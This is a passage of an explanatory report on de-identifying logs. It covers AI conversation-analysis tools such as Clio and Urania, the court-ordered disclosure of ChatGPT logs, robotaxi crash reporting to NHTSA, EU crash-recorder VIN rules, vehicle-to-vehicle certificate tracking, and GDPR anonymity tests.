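Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but too difficult to be a serious risk, because they would have to be picked by random sampling and get past human review, and because Anthropic publishes the sampling dates only after a study. Annamalai and colleagues reply that opening Clio to outside researchers gives more people the knowledge and motive to try. The Imperial test covered only what someone could learn from the published results, so it can't settle this disagreement. Random sampling does make the attack a poor way to learn about a chosen person, because a study that includes one conversation in a thousand has a 99.9% chance of leaving out the one the attacker wants.

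Google's Urania has the same aim but uses differential privacy (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, *Urania*, 2025). According to *SHIP* (2026), a language model first extracts a summary and keywords from each conversation. Urania then adds noise to the keyword counts in each cluster before choosing the most common keywords. A name that appears in one conversation is therefore unlikely to reach the published description, even if the language model failed to remove it. Novak's pagers would probably not appear in the description for the same reason.

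Google has used Urania to study real prompts for making and editing images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that evaluators had preferred Urania's descriptions to those made without differential privacy. Annamalai and colleagues point out that Urania covers fewer topics. Both can be true, because descriptions of common topics can read well even when rare topics are missing.

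Urania also resisted their attack better than Clio did. With Claude models and an epsilon of 25, only 48% of the attack's diagnoses were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. An epsilon of 25 is far too high to guarantee much privacy, so this protection came from the noise's practical effect rather than the formal guarantee. The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each user, so it would be weaker for Novak if the data included many of her sessions.

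Clio and Urania can show engineers which kinds of task fail often, but they can't supply the sessions needed for training. For a common fault, engineers can write their own examples, such as an invented program that sends duplicate messages, and train the agent on those.

### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

A copyright case in New York has tested whether a court will accept redaction as sufficient. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and sought ChatGPT's logs to check how often it had reproduced their articles. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a random sample of 20 million. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, and the order did not affect business, education or API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User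 Logs* (2025).

OpenAI objected, although it was removing personal details before handing over the logs. In a letter to the court, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), it called the order "wholesale production of personal information". District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

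OpenAI then complied, using access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant data. The court therefore accepted redacted chats for restricted use by one side's lawyers and experts, which is a much lower standard than the chats would have to meet to be published safely. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

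In a motion of July 2026, the publishers suing OpenAI alleged that it had redacted the 20 million logs so heavily that they were "unusable", and asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI still relied on it in October, telling the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). News articles are full of names, so masking names could also hide copied passages and lower that count.

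The users in the sample are not parties to the case and have no practical way to check how well OpenAI cleaned their chats. If one chat in a thousand still identified its user, that would be 20,000 chats.

Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that companies should not keep data for longer than they need it. A court can't order a company to hand over logs it has already deleted, but once a dispute begins, the company may have to stop deleting logs. In the copyright suit, the publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting logs even after the court ordered it to preserve them. OpenAI says the Times had sought to make it keep all conversations indefinitely, including those that users had deleted. A short retention period therefore protects users best if the company adopts it before anyone sues.

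## Reporting incidents to regulators and investigators

An operator can protect most of the people in its logs by deleting the logs early, but in the US a robotaxi company has to report serious crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes part of each report. Crash reports are the hardest records to de-identify, because a collision with a cyclist may be the only one in the city that month, and a local newspaper may have printed the date, the place and the cyclist's name.

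### Matching news stories to records

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, tested this kind of matching on hospital records in *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (2013). She paid $50 for a file of nearly every hospital stay in the state in 2011. The file contained no names or street addresses, but it included details such as the patient's age, sex, ZIP code, hospital and diagnoses. She searched that year's newspapers for stories containing the word "hospitalized", which often named the patient and described the accident. Of 81 people in these stories, 35 (43%) matched exactly one hospital record.

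The 43% is a share of people in the news, not of all patients. But the file covered nearly every hospital stay in the state, which removes most of the doubt that arises with small samples, where a record may look unique only because similar people were left out.

*Risks to Patient Privacy* (2018), by Yoo, Thaler, Sweeney and Zang, repeated the test in two other states and matched 28% of the people named in Maine's news stories and 34% in Vermont's. When the researchers coarsened the records to meet the US standard for health data, the shares fell to about 3% and 11%. Coarsening therefore helps even with newsworthy events, but doesn't protect everyone.

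On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. NHTSA's format for public crash records includes the company, month, city, clock time, type of road user and severity of injury. Very few crashes could match all of those details, and news reports add the day and the junction, which the format leaves out. A colleague who knows why the woman was in hospital could find the record even if no news story named her.

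This crash also shows why investigators need to be able to trace a report to the original recording. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, although the car's video showed it, and in 2024 agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. If Cruise had kept only an undated clip with no code identifying the vehicle, NHTSA would have found it much harder to check the reports against the recording.

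### What companies have to file

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current reporting rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. A company has to report certain crashes on public roads if the system was on, or someone tried to turn it on, during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

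The company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated vehicles, the five-day rule also covers crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes involving automated vehicles go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Crashes with less damage are also included if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or if it struck something. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

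The order treats a car as involved in a crash even if it touched nothing, provided that its driving contributed to the crash or someone alleges that it did. The operator of the example fleet would not have to report the hard stop in the 08:14 clip, because it did not lead to a crash. The operator would have to report it if the car behind had run into the robotaxi and caused $2,000 of damage.

The 2025 amendment relaxed several requirements, including the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this deadline had forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, although NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. The agency now expects about 9,574 reports a year, of which 5,425 are initial reports on automated vehicles, 3,704 are initial reports on Level 2 vehicles, and the rest are updates.

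Some commenters wanted NHTSA to collect near misses too. In May, NHTSA rejected that as too much work for the companies and kept the order in its current form (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation. Until then, operators keep most of what their fleets learn from hard stops to themselves, which is good for the privacy of the people in the clips but leaves other companies to discover the same hazards on their own.

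### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the reports as data files every month. The table below combines information from two NHTSA sources. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* is the web page that accompanies the files. *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) explains each field, but NHTSA wrote it for the previous version of the order.

| Field | What the public file shows |
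|---|---|
| VIN | The first 11 of 17 characters, plus a code that stays the same for each vehicle |
| Date | Month and year |
| Clock time | The local time of the crash |
| Coordinates, street address, ZIP code | A redaction notice if NHTSA thinks they could identify someone |
| City and state | Shown |
| Software version | Shown, unless the company claims it as a business secret |
| Whether the car was within its design limits | Shown, unless the company claims it as a business secret |
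| Written account of the crash | Shown, except for parts that could identify someone or that the company claims as business secrets |

Shortening the VIN protects private owners more than robotaxi riders, because a robotaxi's VIN leads only to the company that runs it. It also hides less than it appears to, because the ninth character is a check digit calculated from all the others, which rules out about ten in eleven possible endings. The guide also lists the odometer reading as a public field. Salvage auctions often advertise a wrecked car's VIN and mileage, so someone who found a matching advertisement could probably fill in the missing characters.

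The vehicle code lets a researcher see that three crashes involved the same car. As with traces, the code reveals more about the household that owns a private car than about a robotaxi's riders.

Leaving out the day gives people limited protection because the record still includes the time. Suppose one in a thousand of the example fleet's event clips shows a crash that the operator has to report, or about 12 a month, and a neighbour saw one of them at about six in the evening. If crashes are spread evenly through the day, there is a 63% chance that no other record from that month falls within the same hour. If the neighbour also knows that the car hit a cyclist, and one crash in ten involves a cyclist, the chance that only one record matches rises to 96%.

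The written account is probably the most useful field for a safety researcher, but it is one of three that a company can claim as a business secret. The company must bracket the words it wants to hide and explain why, and NHTSA withholds them until its chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that this can hide critical details of how a crash happened. The file can therefore omit an explanation that would help an engineer prevent another crash, yet still show the time of day, which helps a neighbour recognise the victim.

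State governments see only the public version of crash reports. NHTSA says federal law prevents it from giving them the personal data or business secrets, even when the crash happened on a road the state manages.

### Two bills in Congress

Two bills from early 2026 would change what the public can see. Senator Ed Markey introduced the *AV Safety Data Act* (2026) on 29 January, and Representative Bob Latta introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) a week later.

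| | AV Safety Data Act | SELF DRIVE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Automated and Level 2 | Automated only |
| Crashes | All those in the current order, plus a monthly report of injuries to people outside the vehicle | Those with a death, a hospital trip, an airbag, a tow or a vulnerable road user struck |
| Other events | Unplanned stoppages | None |
| Deadline for serious crashes | Five days, as now | 30 days after the crash or 10 days after the company learns of it, whichever is later |
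| Distance driven | Monthly | Quarterly, for five years |
| Publication | All the information companies submit | Repository data, except business secrets |

Under Markey's bill, an unplanned stoppage includes a car stopping in a traffic lane and being unable to continue without help, even from a remote operator. It also includes interference with public transport, emergency services or roadworks. For each stoppage, the company would report the car's number plate and VIN, along with the date, time, latitude, longitude and duration in seconds. It would also describe the effect on passengers and any involvement of police or other first responders. NHTSA would have to publish all this in a machine-readable form.

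A robotaxi's number plate is already visible to everyone on the street, so publishing it is a smaller privacy risk than it may seem. It would also let residents check the company's honesty. Someone who filmed a robotaxi blocking an ambulance could look up its plate and see whether the company had reported the stoppage. But someone who filmed a passenger being helped out of the car could do the same search, and might learn from the entry that the passenger was ill or that the police had come. Even without the plate, they could find the entry from the exact time and place.

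The bill protects human drivers of Level 2 cars by barring their personal data from the monthly reports. This conflicts with its requirement to report the VIN and plate of every car that stops, since NHTSA treats the end of a VIN as personal data. The bill has no similar protection for robotaxi passengers or pedestrians. NHTSA now removes personal data from ordinary crash reports, but the bill makes no exception for that data. Other federal privacy law might still require some redaction, but the bill as written requires NHTSA to publish everything.

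The SELF DRIVE Act would put crash reports into a national repository and apply NHTSA's existing rules on confidential business information to them. Those rules protect companies' secrets but don't protect people's identities. The reports would include the time and location of each crash, but the bill doesn't specify how precise the public version should be, so NHTSA would presumably continue to make its own redactions. State transport agencies could see the crash data but would have to keep business secrets confidential. They could no longer require companies to send them crash reports unless those reports were identical to the federal ones.

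NHTSA's current order would stop applying to automated vehicles once the repository was running. The bill lists the same crashes that the order requires companies to report within five days, but omits the minor crashes they now report monthly. NHTSA estimates that these minor crashes account for 2,615 of the 5,425 initial reports on automated vehicles each year, so the bill would eliminate almost half of the initial reports.

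Supporters of more publication want to know whether automated cars are safer than human drivers. The Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, who sponsored the data bill in the House of Representatives, says that figures for distance driven would let people compare companies. Brooks (2026) testified to Congress for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, that NHTSA could withdraw its order at any time, while a law would be harder to undo. He also argued that reports of other incidents could reveal a defect before it kills someone. He opposed a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act because it would collect less than NHTSA does now and let companies hide the details of crashes.

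Supporters of the SELF DRIVE Act mostly argue for one set of national rules. Smart Cities Dive (2026) quotes Hillary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, as saying that national standards would support the "safe and immediate deployment" of automated vehicles. Latta called the bill's approach nimble and narrowly targeted. Companies also have a legitimate reason not to give competitors a detailed account of their software's mistakes, though that reason is weaker for stoppages, which anyone on the street can see.

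In February, members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 12–11 to advance the SELF DRIVE Act. Debbie Dingell, who had helped write it, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it. Some opponents thought the bill required too little data, and others objected to its limits on states' power.

Some of the reporting rules could instead become law through a transport funding bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which another House committee approved in May. According to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, the bill would make the reporting in NHTSA's current order permanent as part of new rules for automated commercial vehicles, and would commission a study of whether that reporting is adequate. In June, committee leaders still hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to the final funding package. Ogozalek (2026) reported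 in *Graves* that the House then postponed its vote on it until after the August recess.

Mullin introduced another bill in July, but ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes it as standards to keep automated vehicles from obstructing emergency services, not a new version of the data bill. Neither the AV Safety Data Act nor the SELF DRIVE Act appears to have become law by December 2026. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its new members take office in January 2027.

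### Aviation's trusted intermediaries

The two bills differ over how much to publish, but both send reports straight to the agency that can punish the company. Aviation has long had another way to report incidents. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made nearly the same mistake and survived. They told their employer, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

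The US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The form includes a strip with the sender's name and contact details. A NASA analyst can phone the sender to ask what happened, and NASA then returns the strip and keeps no copy of the name. The aviation regulator generally can't use the report against the sender, and it waives some penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days.

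A fully anonymous log would rule out that phone call. A recording may show that a pilot descended too early, but the pilot can explain that two charts disagreed. Similarly, an operator investigating the 08:14 stop might ask the rider whether the pedestrian had waved the car on before stepping out. Once the operator has deleted the rider code and the time, it can no longer identify the rider to ask.

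NASA also publishes less precise times than NHTSA, giving only the month and a six-hour block. If the example fleet's crash records used the same format, the neighbour's chance of finding only one matching record would fall from 63% to 4%. For someone who knew that the car had hit a cyclist, it would still be 76%. Rare events would therefore remain exposed, and NASA's promise of confidentiality excludes the rarest ones, accidents and crimes.

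Airlines' flight-data programmes are closer to fleet learning because they collect data from routine flights. Software flags events such as an unusually steep approach, and analysts study them without knowing who was flying. A gatekeeper, usually a pilot whom the pilots' union trusts, can link a flight to its crew and contact them in confidence. After a limited time, the airline removes the link. US rules stop the regulator from using the data to punish the airline or its crew, except for crimes and deliberate acts.

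A robotaxi company could copy this by giving the trip history to a gatekeeper outside the engineering team. Engineers would work on clips without rider codes or exact times, and the gatekeeper would contact a rider or remote operator when a clip didn't show why something happened. This would protect riders from curious engineers, though the company as a whole could still identify riders. It would do little for pedestrians, whom the gatekeeper usually couldn't contact. Riders also lack a union like the pilots' to defend the arrangement.

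### Matching cars to crash reports

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) combines data from competing carmakers through an intermediary, the non-profit research organisation MITRE. Each carmaker sends MITRE a list of its cars and their safety features, and states supply police crash reports. MITRE matches the two by vehicle identification number (VIN) and publishes results for all the companies together, so no carmaker sees a competitor's data.

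For its 2025 study, PARTS had data on about 98 million vehicles and 21 million crashes in 16 states. It found that automatic emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in 2015–2017 models and by 52% in 2021–2023 models. Researchers could not have measured this without VINs to match crash reports to each car's equipment, because police officers rarely record whether a car has automatic braking. A rule that forbids companies to store or send VINs would prevent this matching unless both sets of records shared another code.

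The same method could show whether a robotaxi company had left crashes out of its reports. An intermediary could compare the company's list with police reports and, with suitable permission, hospital records. The comparison could also reveal injuries that became apparent only after the car had driven away. The public would see how many crashes were missing, but not the names or exact locations used to match the records.

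Because PARTS combines carmakers' results, its published figures can show that braking systems have improved but not which carmaker's system is worst. NHTSA needs that information to order a recall, so an intermediary of this kind can add to crash reports but not replace them.

The intermediary also has to hold identifying data while it does the matching, and during that time a thief or a court might be able to get the data. NASA limits that risk by returning the name strip once an analyst has finished with the report. PARTS has to keep its VINs longer if it wants to match the same cars to next year's crashes.

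## Rules that forbid recording or sending a vehicle's identity

PARTS could measure the effect of automatic braking because it could match its crash reports to its lists of cars by VIN. European law, by contrast, requires that the crash recorders in new cars be unable to store a full VIN. In 2017 the US government proposed a similar ban for radio messages between cars. Both rules are meant to protect people by removing the identifier rather than controlling who may use it.

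### What a European crash recorder stores

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) made event data recorders (EDRs) compulsory. An EDR stores a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash, and the driver can't switch it off. The requirement has applied to new car and van models since July 2022 and to all new cars and vans since July 2024. A parallel rule for trucks and buses, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2220* (2024), has covered new models since January 2026.

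The technical details for cars come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which writes vehicle standards that many countries share. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), a recorder must save an event if the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, if an airbag or similar device fires, or if the car activates an external device to protect a pedestrian, such as a pop-up bonnet. A change of 8 km/h in that time is a deceleration of about 15 metres per second squared, which is more than a car's brakes can achieve. The recorder would therefore not save the hard stop in the 08:14 clip.

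The recorder stores no video or sound. It measures time from the start of the crash, so its data might show that the driver braked 1.2 seconds before impact, but not the date. The UN regulation excludes the VIN, vehicle details, location, driver information, date and time from its scope. It leaves privacy to national and regional law, so the exclusion does not ban recording this information.

Some of the remaining data describes people. The regulation's definitions include whether seat belts were fastened, whether the front passenger was an adult or a child, and whether the driver was of small stature. According to *EDR in Europe*, an overview by the accident investigators' group EUDARTS, the first version required 41 data elements. Since July 2026, every new car has had to record up to 23 more, including rear seat belts and the status of cruise control.

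### The dispute over four digits

Article 6 of the EU regulation requires that the recorder's data be anonymised and that the recorder be incapable of storing the last four digits of the VIN "or any other information" that could identify the vehicle, its owner or its holder. The data must still show the car's exact type, variant and version, including its safety systems, so that researchers can tell which systems work.

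Hiding four digits does little by itself, because anyone who knew the other 13 characters would have at most 10,000 cars to choose from and could narrow them down with a list of cars damaged that month. The article's broader wording is more important. It arguably also forbids the recorder to store the exact time and place of a crash, since these could identify a car through the police report, which usually records the cars involved.

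Accident investigators had objected to the ban since the Commission first proposed it in 2018. A 2014 study for the Commission had concluded that a VIN was not personal data because researchers can't use it to look up the owner, although the police can. Peters and Bot (2024), who write for EUDARTS, asked why the Commission had ignored this conclusion. Their page shows a VIN behind a windscreen, where passers-by can read it. The study's argument depends on who holds the data, a question that European courts have since considered.

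The dispute grew when the Commission began writing the detailed rules. An early draft, circulated at the start of 2021, would have banned recorders from storing the location, date, time and four digits. The Commission held six meetings with national experts and interested groups between December 2020 and July 2021, according to the memorandum accompanying the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2022). By October 2021, Peters and Bot had seen a new draft that did not mention the four digits. In April 2022 they reported that the final version had removed the clause.

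The ban is still law, though they were right about the detailed rules. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022) doesn't repeat the four-digit clause, but Article 6 of the 2019 regulation only empowered the European Commission to supplement the law, not to delete parts of it. The European Union's consolidated text of 2 August 2026 still contains the clause, word for word.

| Text | Last four digits of the VIN | Location, date and time |
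|---|---|---|
| EU regulation, 2019 | The recorder must not be able to store them | Not named, but forbidden if they could identify the vehicle or its owner |
| UN Regulation 160, 2021 | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| Early draft of the detailed EU rules, 2021 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Detailed EU rules, 2022 | Not mentioned | Not named, but nobody may get the data together with information that relates it to a person |
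| EU regulation as of August 2026 | Same as in 2019 | Same as in 2019 |

In June 2021 Peters and Bot said that the best solution was to delete the clause from the 2019 regulation. In December 2025 the Commission put forward a package to simplify the rules for carmakers, but the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would change only one article of the 2019 regulation, to exempt some electric trucks from speed limiters.

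The 2022 rules also limit how anyone can get the data. An investigator has to plug a tool into the car's diagnostic port, or into the recorder if the crash has destroyed the port. The carmaker must not make the data available over a wireless connection. This ban may protect drivers more than the missing digits do, because it stops anyone from collecting the records of thousands of cars from a distance.

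### What investigators lose

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected mainly that the data would omit the place and time of a crash. In *Concerns regarding delegated acts on Event Data Recorders* (2021), a letter to national officials, ETSC and groups representing cyclists, pedestrians and crash victims argued that modern braking and assistance systems leave fewer marks on the road, so investigators increasingly depend on digital traces. Researchers can't interpret those traces without knowing where and when the crash happened.

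ETSC's *Car black boxes will be virtually useless to safety researchers* (2022) gives the example of a recorder that shows a car was travelling at 70 km/h. A researcher who doesn't know the road can't tell whether that was above the limit. ETSC describes the final rules as a ban on retrieving location, date and time. The rules don't name these fields, so that is an interpretation, but the practical effect is probably similar, because the UN standard doesn't require carmakers to record them and a carmaker that did would risk breaking the EU regulation.

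Peters and Bot say that the record is useless without the last four digits because nobody can link it to a particular case. That is too strong when an investigator takes the data directly from a wrecked car and can see which car it is. The UN regulation also defines two counters that help show which crash a record comes from. One gives the number of times the car had been switched on when the crash happened, and the other gives the number when someone downloaded the data. If they read 5,210 and 5,211, the record almost certainly comes from the latest crash.

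The objection is stronger once the file has left the car. Suppose two cars of the same version collide and each driver blames the other. If someone mixes up the two files, nothing in them shows which car each came from, and a defendant can question whether the police mixed them up. EUDARTS members pointed out in 2018 that an investigator also can't use the VIN to check whether the car had the right airbags. The file should still list the safety systems fitted to that version, but it wouldn't show that a garage had installed the wrong part.

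These rules most hinder researchers who want to follow a car's history. They can't link the crash record to hospital data or a recall, the way PARTS links cars to police reports, unless someone adds another code. The police could write a random case number on both the downloaded file and the crash report. It is unclear whether the 2022 rules allow this, because anyone holding the report could use the number to link the data to a driver.

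ETSC and its co-signatories proposed recording place and time but restricting their retrieval, for instance to cases where national law allows it. This would protect people less than the ban does if someone broke into the recorder, but the recorder holds data only from crashes, so it can't reveal anyone's daily movements. European law's strictest ban on identifiers therefore covers one of the least revealing records a car makes. The ban applies only to this device, so it did not stop Volkswagen from storing the precise coordinates and user records that were exposed in 2024.

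### Recorders for automated driving

Automated vehicles need to record more than a conventional EDR does, because an investigator has to know whether a person or the software was driving. In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a regulation on automated driving systems. It appears to be number 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle standards. UN News (2026) reports that the regulation requires each vehicle to have a data storage system so that safety-relevant data is available for oversight.

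Under UNECE's guidance, these systems should record time-stamped events, such as when someone switches the automated system on or off and when the car leaves the conditions it can handle (GlobalAutoRegs). The rules for conventional recorders don't require a date or time. An April 2026 correction to the draft regulation also required images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). UNECE changed some of the recording specifications again before adopting the regulation in June, so the final interval may differ.

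Fourteen seconds is nearly half the length of an event clip from the example fleet. If the images come from the outside cameras, they will show faces, number plates and shopfronts. Removing four digits from the VIN would not protect the privacy of the people in those images.

The rules for conventional recorders may also change. UNECE's working group has scheduled two further stages, for March 2027 and November 2028 (GlobalAutoRegs). In 2022, France asked the group to add location, partly so that researchers could tell whether a crash happened on a bend or at the top of a hill. It also wanted recorders to log whether a call was in progress on the car's infotainment system. These data would help explain crashes but would also make the records easier to match to a person.

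### The US proposal for messages between cars

In January 2017, NHTSA proposed that new cars broadcast their position, speed, heading and braking to other vehicles about ten times a second. A car could then warn its driver about an approaching car hidden from cameras by a building. Any vehicle within about 300 metres could read the messages.

That purpose made privacy difficult because nearby cars from every manufacturer had to read the messages immediately, so the sender couldn't keep their contents secret. The messages also had to be trustworthy, because a false warning could make a driver brake in front of a truck. NHTSA therefore needed each message to carry a digital signature from an approved device, but a permanent signature would have worked like a number plate that anyone could read by radio.

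NHTSA proposed to exclude VINs, names and other data "reasonably linkable" to a person, and to have each car keep changing the certificate behind its signature. The design that the US government had developed with carmakers works roughly as follows:

1. The car receives a batch of certificates from a central system. Each one proves that the car's radio is genuine but contains no name or VIN.
2. The car signs its messages with a secret key that matches one of the certificates. A receiving car uses the certificate to check the signature.
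3. After about five minutes, the car switches to another certificate. It also has to change any temporary ID, message counter or radio address at the same moment, because one that stayed the same would link the old certificate to the new one.
4. The certificates expire after a week, and the car starts to use a new set.

Vehicles usually receive 20 certificates a week. A commuter who drives for an hour a day, five days a week, is on the road for 60 five-minute periods a week and so uses each certificate about three times. Someone with a receiver near the commuter's home could record a certificate on Monday and recognise it on Thursday. A robotaxi on the road for 12 hours a day would use each certificate about 50 times a week.

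A group of academic cryptographers and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, told NHTSA that an observer could link one car's messages to each other. If so, excluding names and VINs would not be enough to meet NHTSA's own standard, because linked messages form a trace of the car's movements, and a trace that begins outside the same house every morning is reasonably linkable to the people who live there.

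### Following a car from one certificate to the next

An observer can link messages sent under different certificates without breaking any encryption, just as an attacker can rejoin a trace if the operator cut it without leaving a gap. If the last message under certificate A comes from the middle of a lane, and the first under certificate B comes a tenth of a second later from a metre further on, both must belong to the same car. Position errors can make the match less clear in heavy traffic, but the surrounding cars will usually still be using their old certificates, so the observer can rule them out. The messages also include the vehicle's length and width, which help to distinguish a van from a small car.

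Having many cars change certificates together doesn't solve this. If ten cars switch while waiting at a red light, each new certificate appears exactly where an old one disappeared. The cars would also have to stop transmitting for a while. After three seconds of silence at 40 km/h, a car could be anywhere within 33 metres of its last reported position. With 1,000 moving cars per square kilometre, a circle of that radius contains about 3.5 of them, although speed and direction would rule out most. In those three seconds, the car would travel further than its stopping distance without warning anyone. Longer gaps hide the car better, as they do in a stored trace, but safety messages can't be delayed by a minute.

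In *Privacy in Inter-Vehicular Networks*, Wiedersheim, Ma, Kargl and Papadimitratos (2010) simulated an attacker who could hear every message in an area. The attacker used a tracking method similar to those developed for radar. It predicts where each car will be next and assigns each new message to the prediction that fits best. Although the vehicles changed their identities, the attacker could reconstruct long traces for most of them. The researchers doubted that strong location privacy was possible against an attacker with such complete coverage.

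Few attackers have complete coverage. Covering the example fleet's city would take about 430 receivers with a range of 300 metres, and more where buildings block the signal. But an attacker may not need complete coverage. In *Connected Vehicles*, Petit, Broekhuis and colleagues (2015) followed a security car on a Dutch university campus with only two receivers. They could tell which zone it was in 78% of the time and which road 40% of the time. The study mainly tested how few receivers an attacker needs, and following one known car around a campus is easier than picking it out of city traffic.

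A robotaxi operator would have had good coverage without installing roadside equipment. If all 2,000 of the example fleet's cars were on the road, an average of 5.7 would be within 300 metres of any point. If they were spread at random and nothing blocked the signal, 99.6% of the city would be within range of at least one. An operator that kept the messages its cars received could reconstruct the movements of vehicles it didn't own, whose drivers had never accepted its terms. Event logs would hold some of these messages anyway, because engineers would want to know what warnings a car had received before it braked.

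NHTSA withdrew the proposal in November 2023 without ever putting it into force. In 2020, the US communications regulator had given much of the radio band reserved for these messages to other uses and chosen a different technology for the rest. Even with changing certificates, some radio receivers could still have recognised cars by their tyre-pressure sensors, which broadcast the same code for years.

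### What a ban on identifiers achieves

If the file has no VIN, a contractor can't search for it in a repair database, salvage advertisements or a leaked customer list, which would otherwise take seconds and which anyone can do. A changing certificate similarly stops someone with one receiver from finding out whose car has just passed. For the example fleet, removing the VIN from a clip would stop most employees from looking up the car, while barely hindering an engineer studying one hard stop.

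Leaving out a vehicle's identity doesn't stop someone from matching the remaining fields. Suppose a European research file contains 10,000 crash-recorder files from one year, and a particular version of a car accounts for one in a thousand. A neighbour who knows which version the driver has is left with about ten records. If half of the crashes were frontal and a quarter of the cars had a front passenger, and the two are unrelated, only about one of the ten will be a frontal crash with a front passenger. The neighbour could then learn how fast the driver was going and whether both people wore seat belts. The absence of a date gives some protection, because the neighbour can't use the date of the crash to check the match.

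A ban also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. If a faulty or hacked radio sends false warnings, someone has to be able to exclude it from the network. The US certificate system was designed to allow this without letting any one organisation track everyone. Two separate bodies would each hold part of the information that links a car's certificates, and would combine it only for a misbehaving device. Other cars could then recognise and ignore that device's remaining certificates. This arrangement is more complicated than a fixed identity. It resembles the gatekeeper in airline flight-data programmes, who can restore a link when there is a good reason.

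The European rule has no equivalent. An investigator who needs to prove which car produced a file must rely on paperwork, the ignition counters and the pattern of damage, and a curious outsider would use the same kinds of clue. By contrast, one of the bills before the US Congress would make public the full VIN of every stalled robotaxi. Keeping the VIN in a separate, restricted record would let investigators link a file to its car more reliably than they can from paperwork, counters and damage, while preventing casual searches. The privacy of the people in the record would then depend on whoever controls access to it.

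## Deciding whether logs are legally anonymous, and who can still open them

European data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous logs, so an operator can keep them forever, sell them or publish them. If a log counts as personal data, the operator needs a legal basis for each use and must delete the log when it no longer needs it. The US and China use different tests, so the same file can be anonymous in one country and personal data in another.

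### Europe's "reasonably likely" test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, in the law's explanatory preamble, a company deciding whether someone is identifiable has to consider every means of identification that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time needed and the state of technology. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, disregards a means if the real risk of identification is insignificant because the means is illegal or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work.

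The test of whether identification is reasonably likely depends on cost and technology, so an anonymous file can become personal data without anyone changing it. Thees and colleagues tested AI agents on location traces and say the results strengthen the case that identification is reasonably likely, because the agents needed only minutes and a few dollars per person. The traces covered three weeks, so the finding applies more to a rider's trip history than to a 30-second clip.

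A 2014 opinion from EU regulators breaks the test into three more practical questions: whether someone can single out one person's record, link two records about the same person, or infer something about a person from the data. Logs with a fixed code for each rider fail the second, because the code links a rider's records even if nobody knows the rider's name.

### When a VIN is personal data

In *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU applied the test to vehicle identification numbers (VINs). A German association of parts wholesalers wanted the truck maker Scania to provide repair data in a more usable form, along with its vehicles' VINs. The court held that a VIN is not personal data in itself, but becomes personal data for anyone who reasonably has the means to connect it to a person. A vehicle's registration certificate makes that connection because it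 shows the VIN with the holder's name and address.

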